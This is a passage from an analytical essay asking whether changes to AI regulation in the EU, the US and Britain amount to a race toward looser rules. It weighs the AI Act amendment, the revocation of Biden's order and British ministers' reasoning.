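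In Europe, the case for a race rests partly on how politicians presented the amendment to the AI Act. Raposo lists the slogans that surrounded it, including simplification, burden reduction and "protecting Europe’s competitiveness". The timing also fits. Trump signed his order on removing barriers to American leadership on 23 January 2025. Less than three weeks later, on the day the American vice-president criticised European regulation at the Paris summit, the Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI. It proposed the amendment that November.

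The content of the amendment fits a race to attract AI developers less well. Its opening recitals, which set out the EU's reasons, cite late standards, late authorities and the cost of compliance, and mention no other country's rules. The standards did miss two deadlines, and the longest delay applies to the high-risk duties, which depend on those standards. A government in such a race would probably have eased developers' duties first, but the duties on general-purpose models stayed in place, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* points out, and the amendment added a ban that applies to image generators.

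Late standards don't explain the softer duty on staff training or the concessions to medium-sized companies, which the EU justified by the burden on business. Unfinished preparations probably caused most of the delay, and worry about competitiveness probably caused some of the softening. That worry may well have been about competition from US industry, but this wouldn't mean the EU copied US law.

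The American case is simpler because the change of president is enough to explain why Biden's order was revoked. Trump had promised during the 2024 campaign to revoke it. The United States also had no rival with looser rules to match at the time, since the EU and China were both still adding duties. At most, the revocation was the first move in a deregulatory race that others might join.

Britain comes closest to joining it on the record. The business secretary warned that an AI law could cut the country off from the newest models, giving the expected reaction of foreign companies as a reason not to legislate. A race to the loosest rules requires this kind of reason, although this one concerns what companies might do, not another government's rules.
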